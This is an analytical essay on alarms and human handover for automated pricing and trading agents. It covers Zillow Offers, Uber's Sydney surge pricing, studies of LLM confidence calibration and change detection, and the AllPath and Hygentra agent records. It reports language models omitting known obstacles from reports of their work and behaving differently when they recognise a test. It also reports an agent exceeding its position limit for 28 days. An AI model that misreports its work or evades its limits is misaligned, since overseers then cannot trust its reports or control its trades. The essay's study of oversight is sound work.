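**Unsold stock** was harder to interpret because renovations had also slowed. According to the complaint, Zillow had cut what it paid contractors by around 20%, and many stopped taking its jobs. Each home reportedly cost about $225 a day to hold, so an extra 36 days used up the whole 2% guardrail on a $400,000 home. The backlog also hid the pricing problem, because the forecast error on a home waiting for repairs couldn't be measured until it sold. According to the shareholders' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), Zillow was already planning to close the whole business when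 it blamed the backlog for its October pause.

**Data on the wider market** were mixed. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most. Year-over-year growth in the number of these homes sold peaked at 48% in May and fell to about 3% by early November. Part of that drop occurred because the pandemic had frozen the market in May 2020, which inflated the growth figure for May 2021. A trigger based on year-over-year growth would have fired, but partly because of this distortion.

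Some staff did recognize the warning signs. The analyst reviewed homes that had not sold after 60 or 90 days and concluded every time that they would have sold at his own price. His employer judged him on the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a motive to blame the additions, but other former employees described similar complaints in meetings and internal chats. One asked a superior whether the company was worried about overpaying and was told that it now had a greater appetite for risk.

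### Opendoor and Offerpad in the same months

Zillow's rivals faced the same slowdown. RISMedia reports that Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021, 79% more than in the second, and sold just under 6,000. It bought about 2.5 homes for each one it sold, compared with 3.2 at Zillow. An alarm based on unsold stock would have fired at both companies, although only Zillow shut down its home-buying business. The two differed more clearly in how fast they grew, as Zillow's purchases rose by 154% in the same quarter.

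Opendoor kept buying after Zillow's pause, and its finance chief, Carrie Wheeler, told investors that it had put pricing and forecasting first since its founding. Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, also stayed open and ended 2021 with a small profit. Redfin, a property broker that bought homes as a sideline, was more cautious. According to RealTrends (2021), its renovations had slowed from 28 days to 37, and its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, said it would buy fewer homes where it lacked the capacity to renovate them.

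The other iBuyers survived, which suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow Offers to fail. Their survival is weaker evidence that their models were better. In 2022, mortgage rates rose quickly, house prices fell in many of the cities where iBuyers operated, and Opendoor lost more than $900 million in a single quarter. A year after Zillow, Opendoor may simply have met the conditions that its own model could not handle.

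### When people override the model

Alarms are usually meant to get a person to take over from a model that no longer works. If the shareholders are right, people at Zillow did take over, and the costliest purchases came afterwards. At first, they correctly judged that the model was forecasting too little price growth.

But the model's low offers had been a fairly safe mistake. A company that offers 5% too little buys fewer homes and earns more on each, so it loses market share and some possible profit. If it offers 5% too much, many sellers accept and it overpays for every house. Raising the offers replaced the risk of bidding too low with the risk of overpaying, in a market where neither the model nor the managers had a record of accurate forecasts.

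The people who took over also had a target for home purchases, and raising offers was the quickest way to reach it. According to the complaint, Zillow was on course to meet the target by about August, but the employee who described the increases did not think the company then removed them. The analyst recalled additions continuing until November. If someone had needed to renew the override every two weeks, using recent prices as evidence, Zillow would have had several chances to notice that the market had cooled.

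A limit on unsold homes would have protected the company even if everyone had misjudged prices. The limit follows from the loss that the owner accepts:

maximum unsold homes = accepted loss / (average price · largest plausible error)

If the company accepted a loss of up to $50 million and could plausibly misprice homes by 10%, then at an average price of $400,000 it could hold 1,250 homes, including those under contract. Zillow bought that many every 12 days in the third quarter. Such a limit would have ruled out the growth its managers wanted, which is probably why a firm racing a competitor would resist it. But the limit works without a detector, which is useful because a firm can hardly rely on detecting the shift in time when outcomes take half a year to arrive.

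### Uber's prices during the Sydney siege

Pricing agents can also fail within minutes. On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and many people tried to leave the area at once. Uber's program, which raises fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers, increased them to as much as four times the normal level. Customers posted the prices online almost immediately. Uber's local staff at first defended the increase as a way to attract drivers. After about an hour of public anger, the company offered free rides out of the area and promised refunds.

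The program's forecast may have been accurate in this case. High fares probably do bring out more drivers, and in data on ride requests a siege looks much like the end of a large concert. But those data could not show that the public would no longer accept the usual response to high demand.

Uber had already agreed to cap its prices during emergencies in a July 2014 settlement with New York's attorney general. The cap is the highest price from the previous 60 days, excluding the three days with the highest prices. If the four highest daily peaks were 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5 times the normal fare, the cap would be 2.5 times the normal fare. The program can still raise fares to attract drivers, but only within a range that customers have recently paid in normal conditions. Someone still has to recognise the emergency and switch the cap on, and in Sydney Uber's staff took about an hour to decide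 that the ordinary rules should not apply.

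## Experiments on whether language models report unfamiliar conditions

During the Sydney siege, Uber's program had data on ride requests but not on the hostages. An agent built on a language model can also read the news, so it might recognise an emergency and tell its owner. Such a *self-report* would be valuable if it were reliable, but in experiments from 2025 and 2026, many models guessed at facts they did not know, and agents often failed to respond to changes even after seeing evidence of them. No published study seems to have measured how often, or how early, a language model reports that a market has left its validated range.

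### Five ways to obtain a self-report

The simplest way to get a model to report its confidence is to ask for a number. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) prompts a model for its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents give such a number with each action they choose, to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. A trading firm could ask its agent at each decision for the chance that it will finish the month within its loss limit.

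Token probabilities come from the way a language model writes. It produces one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an agent must answer buy, sell or hold, and the three words get probabilities of 0.54, 0.18 and 0.08. Its confidence in buying is then 0.54 / 0.80, or about 0.68. For an answer of n tokens, a common measure is

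confidence = exp[(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ]

because simply multiplying the probabilities would make every long answer look unlikely. Some providers do not release these probabilities, and *I-CALM* (2026) notes that they can differ from the confidence a model states.

A firm that cannot see a model's probabilities can ask it the same question 20 times, with some randomness in its output. If 14 replies are to buy, the agreement is 0.70. This costs 20 times as much as asking once and measures only how much the replies vary. A model that strongly associates falling stocks with rising bonds may give the same wrong answer every time.

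Asking several different models can expose an error that one model repeats. If three models each choose wrongly between buying and selling 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.8% of decisions. But *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that similar training data and reasoning may lead to correlated trading signals. If the errors coincided completely, all three models would be wrong on 20% of decisions and would never disagree.

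Finally, the firm can give the agent a tool for requesting help. Let p be the agent's chance of deciding correctly, q the chance for the person it would ask, V the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking pays if

p < q − c / V

With q at 90%, V at $50,000 and c at $10,000, an agent should ask whenever p is below 70%. If p is 60% but the agent estimates it at 80%, it carries on, which costs the firm $5,000 on average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a fuller rule of this type for a model that can pass its work to a stronger one, and updates the estimate of p as the work proceeds. In the paper's simulations, this rule also fails when the agent's confidence is badly calibrated.

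### Calibration and the share of decisions an agent can handle

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the agent is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts decisions into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. The table shows an invented agent that made 100 decisions.

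| Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Gap, points | Share handled if the agent acts only at this confidence or above | Error rate on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 10 | 70% | 19% |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 10 | 100% | 28% |

The calibration error is 8 points. An owner who accepts errors on up to 20% of decisions could let the agent act when its confidence is at least 80% and send the other 30 decisions to a person.

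An agent can have a low calibration error without giving its owner any way to pick out the doubtful decisions. This agent was right 72 times out of 100, so stating 72% confidence every time would have given it a calibration error of zero. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trains agents with a penalty equal to (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The penalty for a failed task is 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The training also includes a term for the spread of the answers, presumably to discourage the agent from always giving the same number.

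The table describes one set of conditions. Suppose that after a regime shift the agent still states 95% confidence on 40 of every 100 decisions, but only 24 of those 40 are correct. It handles as many decisions as before and nothing triggers an alarm, although 40% of its most confident decisions are now wrong. Sending doubtful decisions to a person protects the owner only if the agent's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

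*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested this on small language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which made decisions in ten changed environments. Additional training and temperature scaling together reduced the calibration error by a factor of two to three. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, so with a constant of 2, 88% confidence in one of two options becomes 73%. A separately trained uncertainty score kept the error rate within the owner's limit far more often than the model's own highest probability did. Adjusting the rule whenever a detector found a change added little, and a single cautious threshold worked best. *SHIFT-JEV* leaves naturally occurring shifts to future work.

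### Knowing that a fact is unknown

A pricing agent for used cars may detect that it lacks a fact, such as whether a truck has been in an accident. It may also detect that buyers' habits have changed since its training data ended, or that its own pricing rule now overpays. Researchers have extensively tested whether agents can detect missing facts. They have tested whether agents can detect change mostly in games and computer tasks, and have hardly tested whether an agent can detect that its own strategy has stopped working.

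The largest public comparison of how models treat missing facts is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 open-ended questions according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It calculates a "hallucination rate", which is really a guess rate:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

In the firm's October results, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

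The guess rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Gemini 4 Argon had a very low guess rate but answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of questions and its guess rate was roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and guess rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%. Leaving aside partly right answers, Carbon answered 63% of the questions and got 7% of those wrong, while Fable answered 90% and got 24% of those wrong. Carbon's pattern is probably safer for a trading firm that can refer questions to a person.

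Guess rates also vary with the test and the version of the model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guess rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. It removed the easiest questions in October, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with later ones. For the same model on OpenAI's own test, the company's launch page first showed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2% (Fortune, 2026). A firm choosing a model would do better to measure the rate on questions like the ones its agent will face.

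Agents also have to recognise missing information during a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the data company Scale AI, gives agents programming and database tasks in which they discover only as they work that information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask a person, even the best models achieved only a fraction of what they could do with full information. Some confidently held a wrong belief and never noticed the gap. Others recognised their uncertainty but still made errors, or asked vague questions and failed to correct themselves.

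The agents that noticed their uncertainty and carried on are a particular concern in trading. *I-CALM* cites similar evidence that models may state low confidence and answer anyway. The firm's software should therefore read the stated confidence and apply the limit, since the agent may not act on its own doubts. *HiL-Bench* also found that after reinforcement learning that rewarded well-aimed questions, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more tasks. The gains carried over between programming and database work.

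None of these experiments tests whether a model reports low confidence when its forecasts are unreliable. The benchmark questions have answers that someone could look up, unlike next week's price. A model trained to decline obscure history questions could still predict share prices with great confidence.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

Kadu, Gopal and Singh (2026), in *EnvOS*, test agents that operate ordinary software while appointments, policies or records change. In one type of test, a value changes after the agent has seen it but before the agent acts on it. The trading equivalent is an agent that reads a price of $100, reasons for 40 seconds and sends its order after the price has fallen to $97. Whether agents caught the change depended on both the model and the interface, so a firm that replaces either one should repeat its tests. Kadu and colleagues also check in advance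 that each change happens and that the task remains solvable, because otherwise an agent may fail due to a flaw in the test.

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took runs in which an agent had succeeded, identified an assumption it relied on, such as where a file is, and broke that assumption. All the agents did much worse on the altered tasks. The agents often encountered evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause and revise their approach. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), hidden rules change without notice, and agents often described a change only partly correctly. Such a description could still work as an alarm, because a person who takes over mainly needs to know that something has changed, but it would be a poor basis for letting the agent redesign its own strategy.

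*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) contains the test closest to a market alarm. A model first explores a small artificial world to learn its rules. The world then starts in its normal state, and at some point one rule changes. The model has to choose an action labelled "I found the change!" as soon as it notices, and then identify when the change happened. It loses points for reporting too early. This scoring covers false alarms and detection delay, both of which a firm needs to measure. A firm could build a market version by altering real returns and headlines from a random date onwards and giving its agent the same action for reporting a change.

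*EvoBelief* (2026) suggests one way to make agents better at recognizing changed conditions. Its agent keeps explicit beliefs about how its world works, which experience can contradict. In one test, the agent has 40 attempts to open a locked door, and after the twentieth a different key opens it. The agent succeeded in most attempts before and after the switch. Systems without such beliefs rarely solved the two harder versions of the test, but those versions also contained unexpected rules from the start, so the switch cannot explain all of the failures. A trading agent could similarly write down that bonds gain when stocks fall. Ordinary software could then count how often that holds and raise an alarm based on the count, even if the agent does not admit a mistake.

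These tests are easier than a market in one respect, because a key that no longer opens a door is clear evidence of a change, while a hedge may lose money for two days by chance. The CUSUM detector in the earlier example needed about 35 days to detect a change in the correlation between stocks and bonds. But news and commentary may explain a market change before the statistics confirm it, and these experiments include nothing similar.

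*SHIFT-JEV* also found a useful signal in what its models decided rather than in what they reported. It compared how often each answer appeared with how often it had appeared before, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose an agent normally buys on 40% of decisions, sells on 30% and holds on 30%, but in its latest 100 decisions it bought 60 times, sold 15 times and held 25 times. Then χ² is 10 + 7.5 + 0.8 = 18.3. If decisions were independent, χ² would exceed 13.8 by chance only once in 1,000 tests. In the study, only this test detected shifts in how common each correct answer was. Trading decisions tend to repeat from day to day, so a firm would need a higher threshold.

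### Judging that a strategy has stopped working

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing whether trading agents can judge their own strategies. Simulated traders follow one of two styles over a year, and every ten trading days they review their returns and decide whether to switch. A separate ledger tracks what the other style would have earned. The study tests whether the agents behave as theories of human investors predict, for example whether loss aversion keeps them in a losing style, and finds that they only partly do. It does not test whether the switches were well timed, but a ledger like this one would be a good starting point for such a test.

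*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that agents are overconfident, and one report that their uncertainty predicts the outcome only once a task is nearly complete. If that holds for trading, an agent might start to doubt a position only after most of the loss has occurred.

In the earlier example, the detector took about 240 days to detect that a good strategy had stopped making money, at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 days. A language model that is given only the same daily returns has no more information, so it can't be expected to do much better. To give an earlier warning, it would need other information, such as a report that several large funds have adopted the same strategy.

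### What self-reports could add

The best argument for self-reports is that a model can use information that price monitors don't use. In August 2007, for example, an agent could have read the analyst's study explaining the quantitative funds' losses and told its owner about it the same evening. A model can also report that an exchange has changed its rules or that a government has suspended a data series the agent relies on. Such events may take an agent outside its validated range before prices move.

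An alert that names the suspected cause and lists the agent's positions could also speed up a handover by shortening the kind of checks that traders made in May 2010. If the named cause is wrong, the alert could waste time, because people may look for evidence that confirms that cause.

### Why they might fail when a firm needs them

The main objection is that an agent's stated confidence may become unreliable in the same conditions as its decisions. Suppose half of sharp falls in share prices are followed by a recovery within a week, and an agent looks for a pattern that is four times as likely to appear before a recovery as before a further fall. When the pattern appears, the odds of a recovery are 4 to 1, and the agent correctly states 80%. In a new regime, only one sharp fall in five is followed by a recovery. The pattern is as informative as before, but the odds are now 0.25 times 4,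 or 1 to 1, so the right answer is 50%. An agent that has not noticed the new regime still states 80%, and the same error leads it to buy. *I-CALM* cites older work showing that model probabilities can become unreliable when the subject changes.

Training may also reward a model for continuing when conditions are unfamiliar. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, guessing never lowers the score. Artificial Analysis' net score subtracts wrong answers, so a guess with a chance p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average and raises the expected score only if p is above 50%. The penalty can be larger in trading, where one confident mistake can lose more than many correct decisions earn.

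Recent models offer some evidence of selective reporting. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so a drill might produce more honest reports than live trading. Neither finding comes from a trading test, but both are reasons to check an agent's reports against its trades and losses.

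### Crises the model has read about

A historical test can make self-reports look much better than they are. If a firm gives a model the market data for 12 March 2020 and the model replies that conditions are unprecedented, it may be drawing on accounts of the pandemic in its training data. The firm could then wrongly conclude that the model can recognise a new crisis. This is a practical problem, since the model in Wang's experiment recalled much of how individual stocks had moved in 2022.

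*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* labels each regime using only information available at the time. This keeps hindsight out of the labels, but a model could still have memorized later events from its training data.

Only events after the training data end are certain to be new to the model, and there are few of them. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge runs to April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, which leaves about 150 trading days by early December. If the market leaves an agent's validated range on one day in 500, as in the example at the start, that period would contain 0.3 exits on average. Collecting 20 exits would take about 40 years, and the firm would replace the model many times in that period.

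Simulated markets avoid the problem because no model has read about them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers control an asset's true value and change its behaviour to create regime shifts, so they know when each one occurs. For all three model families tested, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The models had accurate information about that value and did not have to report the shifts. If researchers withheld the information and gave the models a way to raise an alarm, the same simulation could measure missed shifts and false alarms. It would still leave out most of the news that might give a language model an advantage.

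### Regime detection outside the agents

Some trading systems do not leave the assessment of the market to the model that trades. Pei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems*, use three language-model agents to manage a portfolio of 13 cryptocurrencies. One agent studies prices, one studies activity recorded on blockchains, and one studies the economy and investor sentiment. Each proposes a portfolio. A formula outside the agents then scores the market from prices alone:

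ξ = tanh(r₃₀ / σ₃₀)

where r₃₀ is the return over the last 30 days and σ₃₀ is daily volatility. The score lies between −1 and +1. High values count as a rising (bull) market, low values as a falling (bear) market, and values in between as volatile.

The system bases each agent's weight on its *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. Suppose there are only two agents. A scores 1.0 alone, B scores 0.6 alone, and together they score 1.4. A adds 1.0 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.9, and B's is 0.5. The system updates these values from recent results and multiplies each agent's weight by a factor that depends on ξ.

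In a test on data from March 2023 to December 2025, the system earned more than any other active trading method. The table compares it with holding bitcoin or an equal amount of all 13 assets. The system's figures are averages of five runs and exclude trading costs.

| | Market Regime Council | Equal holdings | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 440% | 280% | 271% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 34% | 43% | 32% |
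| Sharpe ratio, whole period | 1.51 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| Sharpe ratio, bull market | 2.55 | 2.26 | 1.77 |
| Sharpe ratio, bear market | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sharpe ratio, volatile market | 0.45 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The portfolio performed well, but the results give little support to ξ as a detector. Most of the advantage over bitcoin came in the bull market. The table also sorts days by ξ itself, so if the score reacted late, the first days of a crash would count as part of the bull market. With everything else unchanged, using Shapley credits instead of equal weights raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.137 and helped in all five runs, which is evidence for the credits but not for the regime score. The system turned over its holdings about 129 times a year, and with a cost of 0.10% per trade its Sharpe ratio fell to 1.23, compared with 1.13 for equal holdings.

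Recall from training may also have helped the agents. They run on Qwen3-VL, a 2025 model whose training data probably cover much of the test period. The rival language-model systems used the same model, so the comparison with them is fairer than the one with bitcoin.

A simple calculation shows how late the score can be. Suppose the market rises 0.5% a day for 30 days, which adds up to 15%, and then falls 2% a day. Each new day replaces a gain of 0.5% with a loss of 2%, so the 30-day return reaches zero only after six days, when the market is already down 12%. This matters because the system's loss protection cuts positions by

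max(0, −ξ) · tanh(drawdown / 0.15) · 0.40

At a drawdown of 15%, the cut is about 30% if ξ is close to −1 and zero if ξ is positive, so the loss limit is off at the start of a crash that follows a rising market. Pei and colleagues include a separate rule that reduces positions when the score drops sharply, which should help in those first days.

Each agent also gives its own opinion of the regime, and the system measures how much they agree. If they disagree completely, the system cuts the weight of their jointly agreed portfolio by up to a third, typically from 15% of the final portfolio to 10%, and gives the difference to the portfolios of individual agents and pairs. It does not sell or alert a person because of the disagreement. A firm could use the same measure as an alarm, but the experiment does not show whether disagreement comes before losses.

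In AlphaCrafter, a system in the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026), one agent assesses the regime and selects trading signals to match, so misjudging the regime also affects the choice of signals. Asadi and Safabakhsh search a database for past markets that resemble the present one and give a language model the record of how several trading strategies performed in them. The model chooses a strategy but does not set the size of any position. In their stock-market test, this method returned 34%, compared with 26% for the best single strategy.

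The search always finds a nearest match, even if it is poor. A firm could add an alarm, like the distance-based detectors described earlier, that fires when the nearest match is farther away than any match found in its tests. The language model would then choose among strategies only in markets that resemble those the firm has tested, and a person would decide in the others.

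## A live trading agent with and without human approval

A firm that relies on a person to make decisions in unfamiliar markets needs to know how long those decisions take. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports such times for a trading agent that rewrites its own strategies. When a person had to approve each change, the decision took a median of 8.8 hours. Without approval, the same kind of change took effect in about two minutes.

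### How AllPath trades and who checks it

Zhang built AllPath and runs it on a single home computer. The agent trades US shares and options in a *paper account*, which records trades at live market prices but holds no real money. Judging by the size and weight of one position, the account is worth about $100,000. A second account mirrors Zhang's real holdings, but the agent cannot send orders from it, so Zhang places any approved trade by hand. Anthropic's Claude models handle the agent's language tasks.

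Each strategy is a text file containing the reason for holding a share, a set of trading rules (such as selling everything if the price falls below $170), and settings for whether the strategy is active and whether its trades need approval. An ordinary program compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Some rules trigger trades automatically, while others queue an order for Zhang to approve. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies. Zhang can also work out changes with a chat agent.

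The checks have three layers:

- **Code** caps the value of each order and the number of trades a day. It accepts a strategy change only if the file is the same as when the model proposed the change, the version number goes up, and the settings for approval and activity stay as they were. The agent can therefore move a stop-loss but cannot give itself permission to trade without approval.
- **The nightly review** lets the model criticise its own trading, but it has no tool for placing orders and by default can use its other tools at most 12 times.
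- **Zhang** judges whether a change makes sense, using a screen that compares it with the current strategy.

### The 119 proposals

Zhang and Li use "regimes" to mean two periods that differ in who checked the agent's changes, not in the state of the market. In the approval phase, from 11 to 27 August 2026, Zhang had to approve every change. In the autonomous phase, from the evening of 27 August to 2 October, changes from the nightly review took effect once they passed the code checks, but changes from the chat agent still needed approval.

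| Source of proposal | Applied | Rejected by Zhang | Replaced by a newer draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, approval phase | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, autonomous phase | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat agent, autonomous phase | 53 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 113 | 3 | 3 |

All three vetoes came from a person. The code checks rejected nothing, though they did stop three outdated drafts from overwriting newer ones.

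Zhang's two vetoes in the approval phase were in effect disagreements with the agent about whether the market had changed. Chip shares had risen so far that the agent's rules for buying on dips could no longer trigger, so the agent proposed buying near the current price. Zhang thought the rally was a temporary swing in a cyclical industry and preferred to wait, a disagreement that no code check could have settled. Zhang and Li do not report the account's returns, so there is no evidence on whether the vetoes helped. Zhang also wrote down the reasons from memory, about two weeks after the second veto.

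Human review continued in the autonomous phase, but much of it came after the agent had added a rule. The agent added 19 trading rules without approval, and Zhang removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Four of those 11 removals were a single decision, because the agent had added the same rule to four strategies on one night and Zhang removed it from all four eight days later. Removal does not prove that a rule was bad, but eight days is a long time to run a rule that is unsuited to a new market.

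### What the approval times measure

The 8.8-hour median comes from only six decisions, so the typical time is very uncertain. The fastest decision took 11 minutes, and the slowest, which ran over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. Even if the decisions were independent, the 97% confidence interval for the median would span that whole range. Each decision has an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance that all six fall on the same side is 2 · (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

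These were also not emergencies. The review runs after the market closes, and regular US trading doesn't resume for another 17.5 hours at the earliest, so Zhang usually lost little by deciding the next morning. The times include sleep and weekends, so they don't show how long Zhang needed to understand a proposal. Zhang also didn't have to work out the agent's holdings while prices were falling, as someone taking over from it would. With no real money at stake, Zhang may have been less attentive or calmer than an owner facing losses.

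Approving individual orders is closer to an emergency, because it happens while prices are moving. Zhang approved 11 of the 12 share orders that went through the queue up to 2 October. The agent noted in its memory that approval delays for volatile shares were roughly 20 to 120 minutes. In one example, a rule was meant to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038, at least 1.1% lower.

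A miss of that size is normal for such a delay. If a share's daily volatility is 3%, its typical move over t minutes of a 390-minute trading day is

3% · √(t / 390)

which is 0.7% in 20 minutes and 1.7% in two hours. The program that checks the rules can add up to an hour, so in the worst case about three hours could pass between a price crossing a threshold and the order going out.

### A breaker that never tripped

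The autonomous phase had one further safeguard, a breaker triggered by losses, like the limits in the August 2007 example. If the account fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, changes from the nightly review would need approval again until Zhang reset the breaker. The breaker would not have sold anything or stopped the existing rules from trading. It stayed enabled throughout and never tripped.

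The *rule of three* shows how little this says about how often the breaker would trip. If the chance of a trip is p on each day, the chance of none in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of no trips is approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The autonomous phase had 25 full trading days, so the limit is about 12% a day. The approximation works best for samples above 30, and the exact figure here is 11.3%. Zero trips in 25 days is therefore consistent with a breaker that trips about once every nine trading days. To show with the same confidence that it trips less than once in 1,000 days, Zhang would need about 3,000 trading days without a trip, or 12 years. Even this is optimistic, since an account near its peak today will probably be near it tomorrow, and 25 similar days provide less evidence than 25 independent ones.

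Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases do not show that a drug is safe, and advises asking how thoroughly the trial looked for them. Similarly, the breaker is tested only when the account falls far enough to trip it. If that never happened, the breaker was tested zero times, and the rule of three gives no limit on its failure rate.

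A breaker that somebody had accidentally disconnected would have left the same record. Suppose Zhang had thought at the start that there was a 10% chance of such a fault, and that a working breaker would trip on one day in 500. A working breaker then has a 95% chance of staying silent for 25 days, and a disconnected one is certain to. After 25 silent days, the chance of a fault is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 · 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

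so the silence is very slightly bad news.

This kind of fault did occur elsewhere in AllPath. All four of its live strategies were marked as drafts for several days, so the program was not monitoring them and their stop-losses could not trigger. Every screen showed them as normal until Zhang noticed the problem. In another case, the broker's system replied without an order number, but AllPath recorded the order as sent, which used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. Zhang found that fault by reading the trading journal.

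A firm can get better evidence by tripping the breaker on purpose. It could copy the account, feed in prices that push the loss past the threshold, and check that trades require human approval again. If 60 such drills all work, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 5% with about 95% confidence, at least for the kinds of fault the drills can reproduce.

### Rules that the software enforces

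*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* has a much larger record of safeguards that were used. The trading company Hygentra AI ran the study on four of its own agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published the trade records for others to check. The agents closed 2,627 positions between 12 February and 27 August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. About 18% involved real orders, and the rest were simulated at live prices.

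Each agent followed a different strategy, set a stop-loss for every trade and could hold at most five positions at once. Of the money lost on losing trades, measured as a percentage of each position, 97.5% fell within the stop-losses. The agents did not set wider stops after losing. But the study found two serious exceptions:

- One agent went over the limit of five positions for 28 days and held as many as seven. It was also the most profitable of the four.
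- From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change during a move to new infrastructure switched off the execution of stop-losses and profit targets. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two separate days in that period.

The second exception happened to improve the results. One agent's trade returns sum to a gain of 9.9 percentage points, but to a loss of 4.7 points without the 30 positions that closed outside the normal rules during the outage. The agent was trading without the stops that the firm assumed it had, yet their absence would have made an alarm based on its losses less likely to fire.

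Much of the discipline came from the software around the models. People wrote the strategy and risk rules into each agent's prompt. The model chose the asset, direction, stop and target, and a separate engine opened and closed the trade. A losing trade that closed at its stop is therefore mainly evidence that the engine worked. The stops also barely varied under any conditions, so it is unsurprising that they didn't widen after losses.

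Hygentra's test for whether an agent trades more after a loss has another weakness. It compares the share of trades that follow a loss with the share of trades that lose. If an agent holds one position at a time, each trade follows exactly one earlier trade, so the two shares are almost equal however fast the agent trades after losing. Overlapping positions can make the shares differ somewhat, but the time from each loss to the next trade would be a more direct measure.

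Following the rules did not make the agents profitable either. The momentum agent, which made 57% of the trades, lost an average of 0.043% per trade, and would have lost money even if every loss had stopped exactly at its limit. Thousands of trades can also cover few market conditions, according to the study. Volatility was high on only 34 of the study's 208 days, so the agents' validation for turbulent markets is based on about five weeks of data.

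### Which agents a person could take over in time

The timing test requires the handover to finish before losses reach the limit. AllPath's approval times are only a rough substitute for handover times, but they differ so much from the lead times in the earlier cases that the comparison is still useful.

| Agent and alarm | Time after the alarm | Order approval, 20–120 minutes | Median strategy approval, 8.8 hours |
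|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million position falling 1% a minute | 30 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Stock-index futures in May 2010, depth alarm | 11–12 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Agent trading only in market hours, August 2024, VIX above 40 | 6 hours | In time | Too late |
| Fund with 8:1 leverage in August 2007, alarm at a 10% loss | 20 hours | In time | In time |
| Home buyer overpaying by 5%, alarm on its offers, $50 million limit | 3 weeks | In time | In time |

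Zhang's fastest decision took 11 minutes, which might just have been quick enough for the futures agent. The slowest took 80.7 hours, which would have been too late for every agent except the home buyer, and that agent would have committed to about another $7 million of losses in the meantime. Most of Hygentra's four agents also trade too fast for a person to decide the next morning. Three typically held a position for 2.9 to 5.0 hours. Only the fourth, which typically held one for 57.1 hours, would usually still have held it when a person replied.

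A trader on duty should react faster than someone checking an agent in their spare time, but may still be too slow. In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The SEC puts the firm's eventual loss at more than $460 million.

Slow approval does less harm if it applies only to trades that add risk. An agent that waits two hours for permission to buy may miss a profit, but its losses can keep growing while it waits for permission to sell. AllPath partly follows this principle. Some of its stop-losses sell shares without approval, and its limits on order value never prevent it from closing an option position. But a missing piece of software once blocked it from closing options for two and a half hours after it had sold the related shares, so fallbacks that work without a person need their own drills.

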